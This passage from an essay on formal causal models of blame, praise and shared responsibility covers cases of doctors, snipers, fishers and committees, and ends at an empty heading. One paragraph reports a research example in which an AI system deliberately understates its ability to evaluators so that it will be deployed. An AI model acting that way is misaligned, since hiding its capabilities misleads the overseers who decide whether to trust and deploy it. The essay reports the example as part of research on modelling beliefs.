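The formula for blame gives absurd results if we use it to measure praise. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, so by doing nothing he raised the probability that Tom would live from 0 to 1, and he gets the maximum praise. To measure praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare an act with only one alternative, a default act, which is usually doing nothing or whatever people would normally expect. Bob did the default act, so he gets no praise.

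The amount of praise an agent gets then depends heavily on the choice of default. Suppose a lifeguard pulls out a swimmer who would otherwise have drowned. If the default is doing nothing, she has raised the probability of survival from 0 to 1 and deserves full praise on this measure. If the default is what people expect of a lifeguard, she gets no praise, even though she saved a life. Both answers are plausible, and we can't choose between them from the probabilities alone.

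Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also want the degree of praise to increase with the act's cost to the agent, up to a maximum of 1. But their printed formula, δ + (1 − δ)(M + e)/M, gives a value above 1 whenever e is positive and δ is less than 1. Here e is the extra cost of the act compared with the default, and M plays the same role as N. Replacing (M + e)/M with e/M would fix this, as long as M is at least as large as e. For example, if a rescuer raises someone's chance of survival by 0.5 at an extra cost of 60, and M is 100, the corrected formula gives a degree of praise of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. They also base the extra cost on the lowest-cost act that would have worked at least as well, so wasted effort doesn't increase praise.

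Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that people deserve praise only for outcomes they intended, and they define intention by adding utilities to the agent's probabilities. Roughly, you intend to affect an outcome if you would have had no reason to act had that outcome been fixed in advance. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis because of an inheritance, Sibella's is worth nothing, and going to jail is worth −200. If we add that he sees a 10 per cent risk of jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0 and he would still plant it, so he does not intend her death. Now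 suppose each death is worth 50 to him. If either victim alone were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50 and he would still plant the bomb, so the simple test would imply that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all fixed. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

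This definition doesn't explain the difference between Joan and the certain sniper. The sniper believes that the victim will die whatever he does, so fixing the death in advance changes nothing for him, and his reason to fire must come from something else, such as his pay. By this test he does not intend to affect whether the victim dies, just as Joan does not intend to affect whether the three friends are together at the wedding. If we add a variable for the sniper's bullet hitting the victim, and he wants to be the one who makes the kill, he does intend the hit.

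## Whose probabilities should count?

The bomber, Joan and the snipers were all judged by their own probabilities, but the formulas work with anyone's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe two people whose own probabilities seem to be the wrong ones to use. The first drinks several bottles of beer, drives off and runs over a pedestrian, though he may have believed an accident was unlikely. The second is a doctor who prescribes a medicine to a patient with a heart condition, and the patient dies. The doctor had received literature warning of this side effect but was too lazy to read it, so he believed the medicine was harmless. By his own probabilities, withholding it would not have made the patient any safer, so his degree of blameworthiness is 0.

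Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning. Their definition works with any probabilities we consider appropriate, and they give no general rule for choosing them. The choice is a moral one, and it can matter more than the choice of formula. The doctor, for example, gave probability 0.3 to her patient having high blood pressure and 0.2 to the drug being dangerous for such people. Suppose both are true, she prescribes the drug, and the patient dies.

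| What we assume about her | Probability of death if she prescribes |
|---|---|
| She was certain that the drug was safe | 0 |
| She had the doubts described above | 0.06 |
| She had also measured the patient's blood pressure | 0.2 |
| She had read the research but not measured the blood pressure | 0.3 |
| She had done both | 1 |

If she doesn't prescribe, the probability of death is 0 in every row, so the right-hand column also gives her degree of blameworthiness before any reduction for cost.

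Chockler and Halpern also mention the option of using the doctor's beliefs after the death. If her patient also had a 0.1 chance of dying of something unrelated, the death raises her probability that the drug was dangerous for this patient from 0.06 to 0.06/0.154, or about 0.39. They say some legal theories treat beliefs after the event as relevant. Beliefs formed after the death help us find out what killed the patient, but the doctor didn't have them when she made her choice.

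### The agent's own beliefs

The argument for using an agent's actual beliefs is that nobody can choose on the basis of anything else. *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI* (Demirtas, 2023) discusses a supporting case from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Dorfman wants to kill his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. This time the powder really is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman trusted the chemist without good reason. If his evidence justified a probability of only 0.05 that the powder was poison, using that probability instead of his own would reduce his blameworthiness from nearly 1 to 0.05. It would be absurd for his misplaced trust to make him less blameworthy.

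But if only actual beliefs count, people can escape blame by being careless, as the lazy doctor does. The doctor expected less harm than he should have, while Dorfman expected more than his evidence justified. We could handle both cases by calculating blameworthiness once from the person's actual probabilities and once from those they should have had, then taking the larger result. Neither Dorfman's weak evidence nor the doctor's failure to read the warning would then be an excuse. We would still need to know what the doctor should have believed.

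### What should the agent have believed?

One method starts from the agent's actual epistemic state and updates it on evidence she didn't have, as in the table. This fails if she was certain the drug was safe, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from 0. It also fails if she had never thought of side effects and so had no variable for them. The modeller then has to invent a whole epistemic state for her, including how likely she should have thought side effects were before she looked anything up.

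Either way, we have to decide which evidence to include. Including all the evidence available to her usually demands far too much, since a doctor's would cover everything in a medical library she could visit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports a view of Philip Robichaud's that is nearly this demanding. He argues that a driver whose brake lights fail could be blameworthy for a fatal accident even if he had thought that checking them would be good but not required. Under this standard, few drivers would be safe from blame.

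A narrower standard includes only the evidence that the agent had a duty to seek. Chockler and Halpern imagine a lawyer who argues that the doctor should have known about the side effect because the literature documents it well. She should therefore have measured the patient's blood pressure, the lawyer continues, and so should have known that it was high. In the table, knowing about the side effect raises the probability of death from 0.06 to 0.3, and knowing that the blood pressure was high raises it to 1. The order matters, because she might have had no duty to measure the blood pressure if the research had shown that the drug was safe. The causal model doesn't determine these duties, so they have to come from medicine, law or morality.

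Where nobody has written the duties down, we can ask what a reasonable person would have believed. Halpern describes a similar standard for acts in the law of negligence. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a car and injures a bystander is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too. This standard is harder to apply to beliefs, because a reasonable person may notice things that a particular agent couldn't. Some philosophers therefore blame people for their ignorance only if they should and could have known better, and had a fair opportunity to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank, who forgets to turn off a stove and burns the house down. He has never forgotten before, and it has never occurred to him to be more careful. Many people would still blame him, and they can do so under this view, but it is hard to say in what sense he could have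 remembered when his memory failed.

The duty to seek evidence seems the best of these standards, as long as we don't require people to notice what they can't. It also gives a sensible answer when the evidence is misleading. Suppose the research had wrongly declared the drug safe. A doctor who read it would have prescribed the drug with more confidence, and the patient would still have died. So by this standard, a doctor who didn't bother to read it is not responsible for the death, even though she was just as lazy as before.

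### Judging an earlier choice

We can often avoid asking what someone should have believed by judging an earlier choice instead. When the drunk driver hit the pedestrian, he may have been too drunk to steer or to judge the risk, but he was sober when he started drinking. If he could have foreseen then that he might drive home drunk, his choice to drink can make him responsible for the death. Philosophers call this tracing. Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, thinks that a theory without tracing could hardly explain why drunk drivers are responsible.

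In a causal model, tracing means using an earlier agent variable together with the beliefs the agent had at that time. Let Read be 1 if the doctor reads the research when it arrives. At that point, her set D contains Read but not Prescribe, which is a later act that she can only predict. Suppose that if she reads about a danger, she will measure her patients' blood pressure and withhold the drug where necessary:

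Prescribe = ¬(Read ∧ Danger ∧ Pressure)

Death = Prescribe ∧ Danger ∧ Pressure

She assigns probability 0.06 to the patient dying if she doesn't read the research, and 0 if she does. If the drug is in fact dangerous and the patient has high blood pressure, reading the research would have saved the patient, so not reading it caused the death. She is therefore responsible for the death by her own probabilities, and this doesn't depend on giving her beliefs she didn't have.

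Her degree of blameworthiness is only 0.06, however, whereas on the lawyer's argument it is 1. The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Using the fully informed probabilities means judging her as if she had known the drug would kill, and skipping one's reading is not as bad as knowingly giving a lethal drug. The lower figure also covers only this patient. If she expected to prescribe the drug to 20 such people, her probability that at least one would die is about 0.2, since the drug is dangerous either for everyone with high blood pressure or for none of them.

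The drunk driver is harder to fit into this scheme, because most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone. If drinking that evening raised the probability of a death by one in 1,000, his blameworthiness is only 0.001, even if we use the correct probability. Timpe suggests that blame also depends on how serious the possible harm is. He compares Alvin, who juggles watches borrowed from strangers in a busy station, with Bertha, who juggles glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but Bertha has to take the possibility more seriously. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula includes what the alternative would cost the agent but not how serious the harm to others would be, so better probabilities alone can't explain why we blame drunk drivers so severely.

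### How far back can we go?

Some philosophers think that tracing excuses far more people than we would expect. The Encyclopedia describes their argument, which has three steps:

1. People are blameworthy for a wrong act only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or if their ignorance was itself blameworthy.
2. We can't choose our beliefs directly, so ignorance is blameworthy only if an earlier blameworthy act led to it.
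3. The first step also applies to that earlier act, so we have to keep going back until we find someone knowingly doing wrong.

Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy, who defend this argument, think people seldom decide to stay ignorant while consciously believing they shouldn't. If the doctor ignored the research because she expected it to be dull, she may never have knowingly done anything wrong.

The definitions based on causal models largely avoid this regress, because their epistemic condition concerns the probability of an outcome and not the wrongness of an act. The doctor meets it if she thought that ignoring the research made a death even slightly more likely. But the condition is so easy to meet that it also made the man who ran away from the bomb responsible for the explosion. Almost every choice makes some harm slightly more likely, so we can almost always find an earlier choice to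 blame.

Manuel Vargas has raised a different objection, which Timpe discusses at length. Jeff is a middle-aged manager who rudely and insensitively lays off a group of employees. He doesn't realise he is rude, because he blames people's reactions on their own faults. He became like this at 15, when he deliberately made himself more of a jerk because he thought girls preferred jerks. Jeff seems responsible for how he treated the employees. Yet at 15 he could not reasonably have foreseen that his plan would lead to this, and now he acts from habit without noticing. There seems to be no time at which he both had a choice and could foresee the result. In a model of his decision at 15, his signature would not contain a variable for the layoffs.

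Timpe replies that the epistemic condition should require only a reasonable belief about what might happen, which the agent needn't have had consciously in mind. Describing the outcome less precisely also helps. A boy of 15 can foresee that a jerk will hurt people's feelings, even though he can't foresee a particular meeting. This makes Jeff responsible for becoming someone who hurts people, though perhaps not for hurting these employees. To decide whether he is responsible for hurting them, it seems better to look at the meeting itself. He could have chosen other words, and years of other people's reactions had given him evidence about his manners, but he had explained that evidence away.

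### When is ignorance a complete excuse?

Some ignorance excuses people completely. In an example from the philosopher Rik Peels, a father gives his daughter chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. He has no reason to suspect anything, so he is not to blame at all. If he had heard on the news that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and had noticed that the chocolate bar was already open, he would be partly to blame, though less than if he had known about the poison. Peels holds that ignorance excuses completely only when the person believes the opposite of the truth or has never considered the matter. Someone who has considered it and suspended judgement has at most a partial excuse.

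Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025) turn this into a system of logic in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*. The agent considers possible worlds, and in each one a statement can be true, false or neither, where "neither" means that the agent isn't considering the question. The father's ignorance that the chocolate might be poisoned is excusable if that statement is true in the actual world but not in any other world he considers. The news removes his excuse by adding a world in which the statement is true, unless the news contradicts something he already knows.

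The corresponding change to an epistemic state is to add causal settings in which the chocolate is poisoned. But the logic has no probabilities, so the father loses his complete excuse whether he thinks the risk is one in a million or one in two. It also doesn't represent how people came to be ignorant. The lazy doctor was certain that the medicine was harmless, so he has a complete excuse by this test. To avoid this, we would need to add a condition about why he was certain.

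### Ten marksmen

Chockler and Halpern calculate the degree of responsibility from the true causal setting, and the degree of blame by averaging responsibility over the settings the agent considers possible. They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle contains live bullets and the rest contain blanks, but nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies.

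The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each man thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have the live bullets, his degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. A marksman's degrees of responsibility and blame can differ even more if he is wrong about his own rifle.

| Rifle | What the marksman believes | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame |
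|---|---|---|---|
| Live | All ten rifles are equally likely to be live | 1 | 0.1 |
| Blank | All ten rifles are equally likely to be live | 0 | 0.1 |
| Live | His own rifle is certainly blank | 1 | 0 |
| Blank | His own rifle is certainly live | 0 | 1 |

Under Beckers's three conditions, neither of the men who are certain is responsible for the death. The one with the live rifle fails the epistemic condition, and the one with the blank fails the causal condition. That seems right, but the man who is certain he is killing the prisoner behaves much worse, and the degree of blame reflects this. Chockler and Halpern suggest that both numbers may be relevant in court.

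The degree of blame also does not distinguish a one-in-ten chance of being the only killer from the certainty of being one of ten. It was the same, 0.1, for each member of the earlier squad of ten, who all had live bullets and knew it.

Objective chances, on which Vallentyne based his 2008 account of causation, would give another answer. They are the same for everyone, so nobody can reduce his responsibility by wishful thinking. But they change over time. Before an officer hands out the rifles, each man has a 0.1 chance of getting the live one. Afterwards, one man is certain to kill the prisoner if he fires and the others are certain not to, so the chances match the degrees of responsibility. And if objective chances replaced beliefs, the father who knew nothing about the poison would be as responsible as someone who had poisoned the chocolate himself. Vallentyne avoids this because responsibility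 in his account also depends on what the agent believes about the chances.

### Relying on other people to do wrong

Sarah Hiller and Jobst Heitzig adopt Vallentyne's view of causation in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, their 2021 paper on climate action, but they leave out the agent's beliefs about what other people will probably do. They think such beliefs make it too easy to escape responsibility. A soldier in a firing squad can say that someone else would almost certainly have shot the prisoner, and so can all the others. (The same problem arises for fishers who each expect the others to overfish.)

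In one example, the first person may or may not load a gun before passing it to the second, who decides whether to fire it at an innocent victim without knowing whether it is loaded. If the second person fires believing there is a 0.1 probability that the gun is loaded, his blameworthiness is 0.1 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. Hiller and Heitzig hold him fully responsible, because he had to allow for the possibility that the shot would kill. On their view, it also makes no difference whether the gun was really loaded, since that was beyond his control.

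This is attractive for the gun, but it goes too far as a general rule. A driver who crosses a junction on a green light relies on other drivers to stop at the red one. If one of them doesn't and a passenger dies in the collision, we excuse the first driver because she had good reason to expect everyone to stop. So beliefs about other people's choices sometimes excuse. The difference seems to be that she relied on others to do what they should, while the soldier relies on others to kill the prisoner if he doesn't. Both may be equally confident, so no choice of probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

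Hiller and Heitzig do use probabilities for natural events when there is good evidence for them, but they face a different difficulty when there is none. Suppose humanity must decide whether to heat the planet without knowing whether an ice age is coming. Heating will be catastrophic unless an ice age is coming, in which case not heating will be. They acknowledge that, without a probability for the ice age, we have to hold humanity responsible whatever it does or not at all.

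### Does anything outside the agent matter?

Demirtas argues that moral responsibility depends only on factors internal to the agent. He would drop the causal condition, so marksmen with the same beliefs and motives would be equally responsible, regardless of who had the live bullets.

Demirtas argues that even the truth of an agent's beliefs is irrelevant to blame, using a case adapted from the philosopher George Sher. Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A long dispute with the school distracts her, she forgets about the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Many philosophers think she is blameworthy because she should have remembered. Demirtas then changes the case so that the dog was never in the van, although Alessandra believed she had left it there. She forgets about it in the same way, and he thinks she is just as blameworthy. He concludes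 that blame depends on what she should have taken to be true, whether or not it was true.

This is convincing as a judgement of how careless she was, but in the second version no dog collapsed, so there is no collapse for her to be responsible for. Demirtas accepts that his view makes consequences irrelevant to moral responsibility. He applies this to AI and concludes that nobody is morally responsible for what an AI system does, since that is at most a consequence of what people did. He adds that people could still owe compensation for the harm.

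What someone should have believed may also depend on things outside her mind. Suppose two doctors leave their post unopened for the same reasons. The first doctor's post contains a warning about a drug's side effect, while the second's contains only advertisements. Both doctors prescribe the drug, and both patients die of the side effect. If we go by the evidence that each had a duty to seek, only the first doctor should have believed that the drug was dangerous, although their thoughts were exactly alike. Demirtas could trace the blame to their earlier choice to ignore the post, judge that choice by what they believed then, and conclude that both were equally wrong. That is a good account of how careless they were. But opening the post would have saved only the first patient, whose family has a complaint that the second patient's family does not.

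## What changes when several agents act and model one another?

Three fishers share a lake, and the stocks will collapse if two or more of them overfish this year. Each thinks the other two will each overfish with probability 0.9, independently, so he decides to take what he can while the stocks last. All three overfish, and the stocks collapse.

If the first fisher overfishes, the stocks survive only if both of the others hold back, so the probability of collapse is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. If he holds back, the stocks collapse only if both of the others overfish, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If we ignore costs, his blameworthiness on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is 0.99 − 0.81 = 0.18, and the other two score the same. If he instead thinks the other two act together, so that both overfish with probability 0.9 and both hold back otherwise, he also thinks his own choice makes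 no difference, and he scores 0.

We can't fix this by saying he should have had different beliefs, as we did with the lazy doctor, because the others did just what he predicted. Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate this with a lake with 100 fishermen, where ten are enough to kill all the fish. Each fisherman is almost blameless on the individual measure, although together they are clearly to blame.

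### Scoring the group

Friedenberg and Halpern's remedy is to score groups first. They ask what a group's members could have achieved by coordinating, for example by paying for sensors or lobbying for a legal limit on catches. The score depends on whether the members could have done this and what it would have cost, not on whether they wanted to.

A causal model of every possible negotiation would be hopelessly complicated. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore represent each attempt to coordinate by its result, which is a new epistemic state. If Pr₁ gives the probabilities as they were and Pr₂ gives them as they would have been after the attempt, the group's blameworthiness relative to that attempt is

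max(0, Pr₁(O=o) − Pr₂(O=o)) × (N − c)/N

Here c is the extra cost to the group, including the cost of coordinating and of what the members then do. N sets how much cost matters, as in the individual formula. The group's score is the largest result among attempts with a finite cost.

Suppose the fishers can make agreements for free and lose nothing by holding back. By the first fisher's beliefs, given that he overfishes, the scores are as follows:

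| Group | Lowest probability of collapse it could achieve | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The first fisher | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| The second or third fisher alone | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Any two fishers | 0 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0 | 0.99 |

### Dividing the blame

To divide the group's score among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way of sharing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the agents join the group one at a time, in random order. Each adds something to the group's score on joining, and an agent's share is the average of what that agent adds over all possible orders. For n agents, the share of agent j is

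the sum, over all groups G that include j, of (|G| − 1)! (n − |G|)!/n! × (score of G − score of G without j)

where |G| is the number of agents in G. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which j's arrival completes exactly the group G.

The first fisher is equally likely to join first, second or third. If he joins first, he adds 0.18. If he joins second, he adds 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90, and if he joins last, he adds nothing. His share is (0.18 + 0.90 + 0)/3 = 0.36, which is twice his individual score. By the same method, the second and third fishers get 0.315 each, and the three shares add up to 0.99.

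Friedenberg and Halpern defend this method by showing that no other satisfies three conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score of the whole group.
- Symmetry: giving the agents different names doesn't change anyone's blame.
- Strong monotonicity: an agent who adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another gets at least as large a share in the first.

They illustrate the result with a committee of seven voting on a bill that everyone thinks should pass. It needs four yes votes, but five members vote no. One of these five thought that each of the other six would vote yes with probability 0.6. She also thought that any n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's probability of voting yes by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost 2,000. The whole committee's score is then 0.390, and her share is 0.073.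 If changing her vote would have cost only 500, her share is 0.120. If she thought pressure would raise the probability by only 3n points, the committee's score falls to 0.317, but her share rises to 0.079 because her own vote matters more when the group can do less. A member with the original beliefs who votes yes still has a share of 0.022, since she could have pressured the others.

### Must the shares add up?

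Most objections to this method concern Efficiency. The philosopher David Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a fixed amount contributed by each. Friedenberg and Halpern think he would reject Efficiency.

Efficiency also weakens the remedy in the case it was meant for. The group's score is at most 1, so if 100 fishermen are in the same position, Efficiency and Symmetry together limit each fisherman's score to 1/100, and each is still almost blameless. By contrast, the law sometimes allows an injured person to recover the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that legal penalties depend on more than blameworthiness.

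The shares can even be smaller than the individual scores. Suppose the three fishers speak different languages and can't make any agreement, though each can still hold back by himself. The most that any of them can then lower the probability of collapse is 0.18, so this is also the score of the whole group. The first fisher adds 0.18 if he joins first, but only 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09 if he joins second or last, so his share is 0.12. He gets a third less blame than under the individual measure because his neighbours could have done something too, even though he could have prevented just as much.

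It is also hard to decide whose epistemic state to use. The first fisher's share is 0.36 by his own beliefs, and by symmetry each of the others also gets 0.36 by theirs. These shares add up to 1.08, more than the 0.99 to be divided. Efficiency therefore holds only if we judge everyone by a single set of beliefs. For instance, an observer who knew that all three would overfish would give each of them 1/3.

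Using each person's own beliefs still has advantages. If the first fisher calls a meeting and nobody comes, he has good reason to think agreement is impossible, and his share falls to 0.12. The others know they could have come, so their shares stay at 0.36. This seems fair, and Efficiency seems the right condition to give up. Efficiency makes sense for dividing a bill, which nobody should have to pay twice, but we can blame one fisher more without blaming another less.

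### Modelling other people's decisions

Each fisher believed that each of the others would overfish with probability 0.9. To judge whether this belief was reasonable, we need a model of how he thought the others would decide, which may include what he thought they believed about him.

*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2013) represents such beliefs with a common prior. All agents start with the same probabilities, and their beliefs differ only because they have observed different things. A single network can then represent every agent's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs, but the common prior rules out agents who have seen the same evidence and still disagree.

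Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, model agents who disagree about the situation they are in. Each block in their networks is an influence diagram for several agents that shows one view of the situation. A special variable in each block gives the probability one agent assigns to another agent using a particular block to make a decision. In their main example, a baseball manager knows that one of the other team's runners is slow, but thinks with probability 0.8 that the other manager believes the runner is fast. The runner is slow in one block and fast in the other. Blocks can also refer to each other in a circle, which represents endless reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think".

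Gal and Pfeffer distinguish an agent's best response from what the agent will actually do. Suppose the second sniper sees that his best response is to hold his fire, but has a 0.3 chance of panicking and shooting. The strategy he actually plays is then to shoot with probability 0.3, and the first sniper needs that probability to work out how likely the victim is to die.

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (multi-agent influence diagrams), separate the truth from the agents' beliefs more explicitly. Their framework has a set of subjective models, one of which is marked as the objective model. Each model contains a diagram of the situation and, for every agent, a probability for each model in the set. Since those models also contain probabilities, a single model specifies what each agent believes, what each believes about the others'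 beliefs, and so on. The only restriction is that agents know their own beliefs. They don't need a common prior, and they can all give the objective model probability 0.

This extends Beckers's responsibility setting, which also distinguishes the true model from the agent's own but doesn't include the agent's beliefs about others' beliefs.

### Two reluctant snipers

Suppose our two snipers have orders to shoot, but neither wants to kill the victim. A sniper who fires loses 2 units of utility. If he refuses while his colleague fires, he faces a court martial and loses 5. If both refuse, their officers drop the matter and neither loses anything. They have to decide at the same time, without talking, and either bullet would kill the victim.

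Each knows that the other is reluctant, but worries about how he looks to the other. Their beliefs form a tree:

- In the objective model, both snipers are reluctant.
  - The first sniper thinks that one of two models is true:
    - with probability 0.7, the second sniper is reluctant but certain that the first will fire;
    - with probability 0.3, the second sniper is reluctant and certain that the first will refuse.
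  - The second sniper has the same beliefs with the roles reversed.

Both snipers are mistaken, because neither is certain of what the other will do. A common prior would have to give the objective model probability 0, since neither sniper considers that model possible.

Foxabbott and colleagues solve such trees from the bottom up, by a method they call recursive best response:

1. At the bottom, a second sniper who is certain that the first will fire loses 2 by firing and 5 by refusing, so he fires. One who is certain that the first will refuse loses 2 by firing and nothing by refusing, so he refuses.
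2. We replace the second sniper's beliefs in each model with the act they lead to. The first sniper now expects him to fire with probability 0.7. Firing costs the first sniper 2, while refusing has an expected cost of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so he fires.
3. The second sniper reasons in the same way and also fires.

The victim dies, although both men would have preferred to refuse together.

The usual solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best given the strategies of the others. Both snipers refusing is also an equilibrium here, since neither would gain by firing alone. But it doesn't fit their beliefs, because the first sniper would have to expect the second to refuse as well. He thinks it 70 per cent likely that the second expects him to fire, and a rational person who expected that would fire too. Foxabbott and colleagues object that in equilibria of this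 kind, an agent can expect others to act irrationally by their own beliefs, with no explanation of why they would.

Recursive best response avoids this, but the modeller has to decide what people believe at the bottom of the tree. If the snipers' probabilities were 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, refusing would have an expected loss of only 1.5, so both would refuse and the victim would live.

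The first sniper raised the probability of death from 0.7 to 1 according to his own beliefs, so his individual score is 0.3 before any reduction for cost. If the two snipers could have talked freely and refused without loss, the pair's score is 1 and his share of it is (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65. The score of 0.65 seems better if he had a chance to ask what his colleague was going to do, and 0.3 seems better if he didn't.

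In Foxabbott and colleagues' example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its ability honestly. The human can see how capable the system is and deploys it only if its report is true. The system wrongly believes that the human can't see its ability and will reject any system that looks too capable. It therefore always reports low ability. When its ability is high, the human sees that the report is false and doesn't deploy the system.

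### Gaps and diffusion

Several recent papers examine whether a group of agents can make decisions in a way that always leaves exactly one agent responsible for the outcome. A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no agent is responsible, and diffusion of responsibility occurs when more than one is. These papers use a stricter test than the probabilities above: an agent is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

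When the three fishers act at the same time, none of them can guarantee that the stocks survive, so there is a gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study what happens when agents act in a fixed order and see all earlier choices. For the fishers, the answer depends on who overfishes:

| Who overfishes | Who could have guaranteed that the stocks survive |
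|---|---|
| First and second, whatever the third does | Nobody |
| First and third | The third |
| Second and third | The second and the third |

Taking turns therefore leaves a gap in the first row and creates diffusion in the last.

In Jiang and Naumov's example, a dance team of one woman and two men will be disqualified unless the woman and at least one man wear the same colour. If they choose their costumes independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible for a disqualification. If the woman chooses first, each man can match her, so both men are responsible. If she chooses last, only she can guarantee a match, so only she is responsible. The right order can therefore remove a responsibility gap without causing diffusion. It can't remove diffusion that already exists when everyone acts at once, because anyone who can guarantee a good outcome in that case can still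 do so when they take turns.

Some decisions can leave nobody responsible, whatever order the agents act in. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible for the execution, because the governor can't overrule the board and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency without the governor's support.

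Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has already happened. They prove that a procedure avoids responsibility gaps, so that someone is always responsible for the outcome, whether yes or no, if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, however the decision unfolds, it reaches a point where one agent can guarantee a yes and can also guarantee a no. For example, a dean who can decide a question alone but passes it to a committee is responsible for whatever the committee decides, while no single committee member is.

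The result doesn't extend to three outcomes. Suppose one person can choose A or hand the choice to a colleague, who then chooses B or C. The first person could have prevented any of the three, so there is no gap. But neither person is ever able to guarantee whichever of the three they want, so there is no dictator.

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a similar result about diffusion for any number of outcomes, where agents act one at a time and see all earlier choices. Every procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, and with only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. A procedure with a dictator can still have diffusion, however. Under the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator in this sense because it can pass a law despite the president's veto or reject it outright. But if the president vetoes a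 bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure because both could have made it law. Naumov and Tao mention that a secret majority vote avoids diffusion without a dictator. With three or more voters, it does so only because no voter is ever responsible for anything.

Jiang and Naumov look for responsibility only when the outcome is bad, which makes it easier to avoid gaps. They also ask how hard it is to check a procedure written as a logical formula. Checking that it has no diffusion is Π₂-complete, and checking that it has no gaps is Π₃-complete. The subscript counts the alternations between "for every" and "there is" in the question, and computer scientists generally expect problems with more alternations to be harder. Checking that a procedure has neither diffusion nor gaps is only Π₂-complete, so it is easier, in this sense, to check that exactly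 one agent is always responsible than to check that at least one is. This is because once an agent can guarantee a good outcome, nobody who acts later may be responsible as well, so that agent's choice must settle whether the outcome is good.

All these results depend on the requirement that an agent could have prevented the outcome "whatever the others did", which is too strict for the clemency board. If the board expected the governor to support clemency with probability 0.8, its refusal raised the probability of execution from 0.2 to 1, so it would be strange to say that the board bears no responsibility. The test can also be too harsh, because it ignores beliefs. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry that is too heavy to stop runs into him. Only he could have guaranteed that they would not collide, by driving on, so under the test only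 he is responsible, even if he never saw the lorry.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) attributes responsibility using probabilities instead of guarantees. For example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and will crash only if neither stops. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2; for the second, the probability is 0.6. Neither brakes, so they crash. Neither car could have guaranteed safety, so there would be a responsibility gap under a test that requires a guarantee.

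Mu and Najib divide the responsibility with the Shapley value, which here amounts to Friedenberg and Halpern's calculation without costs. The first car could have lowered the probability of a crash by 0.8 alone, the second by 0.4, and the two together by 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. Each car's share is the average of the reduction it could have made alone and the reduction it could have added to the other's. The first car's share is therefore (0.8 + 0.48)/2 = 0.64 and the second's is (0.4 + 0.08)/2 = 0.24. These add up to 0.88, so the cars share responsibility for all the risk they could have avoided, and neither is responsible for the remaining 0.12. The car that could stop more reliably gets the larger share, although both did the same thing.

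Mu and Najib also show how to find equilibria in which agents weigh their rewards against the responsibility they would incur. Such agents need to know how their responsibility changes with the description of the outcome. It can fall when the outcome is described more broadly, even if the broader outcome is avoidable, though Mu and Najib wrongly claim that it cannot. For Jones's injection, with Jones as the only agent, their measure gives him a responsibility of 0.9 for death from an allergic reaction but only 0.7 for death from any cause, because the patient might have died of the disease without the injection.

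## Can an agent's causal beliefs be found out, and do people judge by them?

So far we have stipulated what each sniper, doctor or fisher believed. In a real case someone has to find out, and people who have caused harm often have good reason to say they never expected it. Economists therefore prefer to infer beliefs from choices, and Halpern and Piermont extend this method to causal beliefs.

### Inferring beliefs from preferences

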